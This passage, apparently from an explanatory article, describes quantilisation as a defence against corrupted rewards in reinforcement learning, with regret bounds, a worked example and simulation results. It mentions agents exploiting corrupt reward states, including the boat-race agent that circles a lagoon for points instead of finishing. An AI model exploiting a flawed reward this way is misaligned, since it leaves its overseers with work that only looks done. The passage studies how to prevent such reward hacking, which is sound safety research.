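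The choice of δ involves a trade-off. A high threshold leaves few states to choose from, so the corrupt ones may be a large share of them. A low threshold admits more sound states but lets the agent settle for less reward. With |S| states, of which at most q are corrupt, the best balance in the proof is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|). The average regret per step is then at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

With 100 states, two of them corrupt, an agent that commits to a single favorite state can lose 0.99 per step. The threshold in this case is about 0.86. Under the assumptions, about 14 or more states reach it, and at most two of those are corrupt. An agent that picks at random among them therefore has about an 86% chance of picking a sound state with a reward of at least 0.86, which limits its average regret to about 0.26. If only one state in a thousand is corrupt, the limit is 0.06.

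The bound assumes that high rewards are common, so that good states far outnumber corrupt ones, and that the agent can stay in any state. It does not help when errors are the majority. At the start of Moya and colleagues' experiment, 56% of accepted responses were wrong, so an accepted response picked at random would probably have been wrong.

The grid simulation shows the effect of this assumption. With four good tiles and one corrupt one, the quantilising agent's average true reward was between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on δ, compared with about 0.01 for Q-learning. With only one good tile, the quantilising agent's average was between 0.05 and 0.38. Results varied greatly between runs because the agent commits to one tile in each run and may still pick the corrupt one.

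Quantilising over states protects an agent better than ordinary randomness in its actions does. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt one. An agent that sometimes acts at random will usually end up in the corrupt state, whereas a quantilising agent picks between the two states with equal probability. Picking at random among high-scoring policies has the same weakness as random actions, because many policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state.

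Everitt and colleagues therefore also define a version for tasks where the agent must keep moving, which picks among policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. This version is impractical because it has to evaluate every possible policy first, and its guarantee is often weak. They leave a practical approximation to future research, but they speculate that a quantilising agent could avoid circling in the lagoon in the boat race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent willing to give up that much observed reward could choose from many policies that finish the race.
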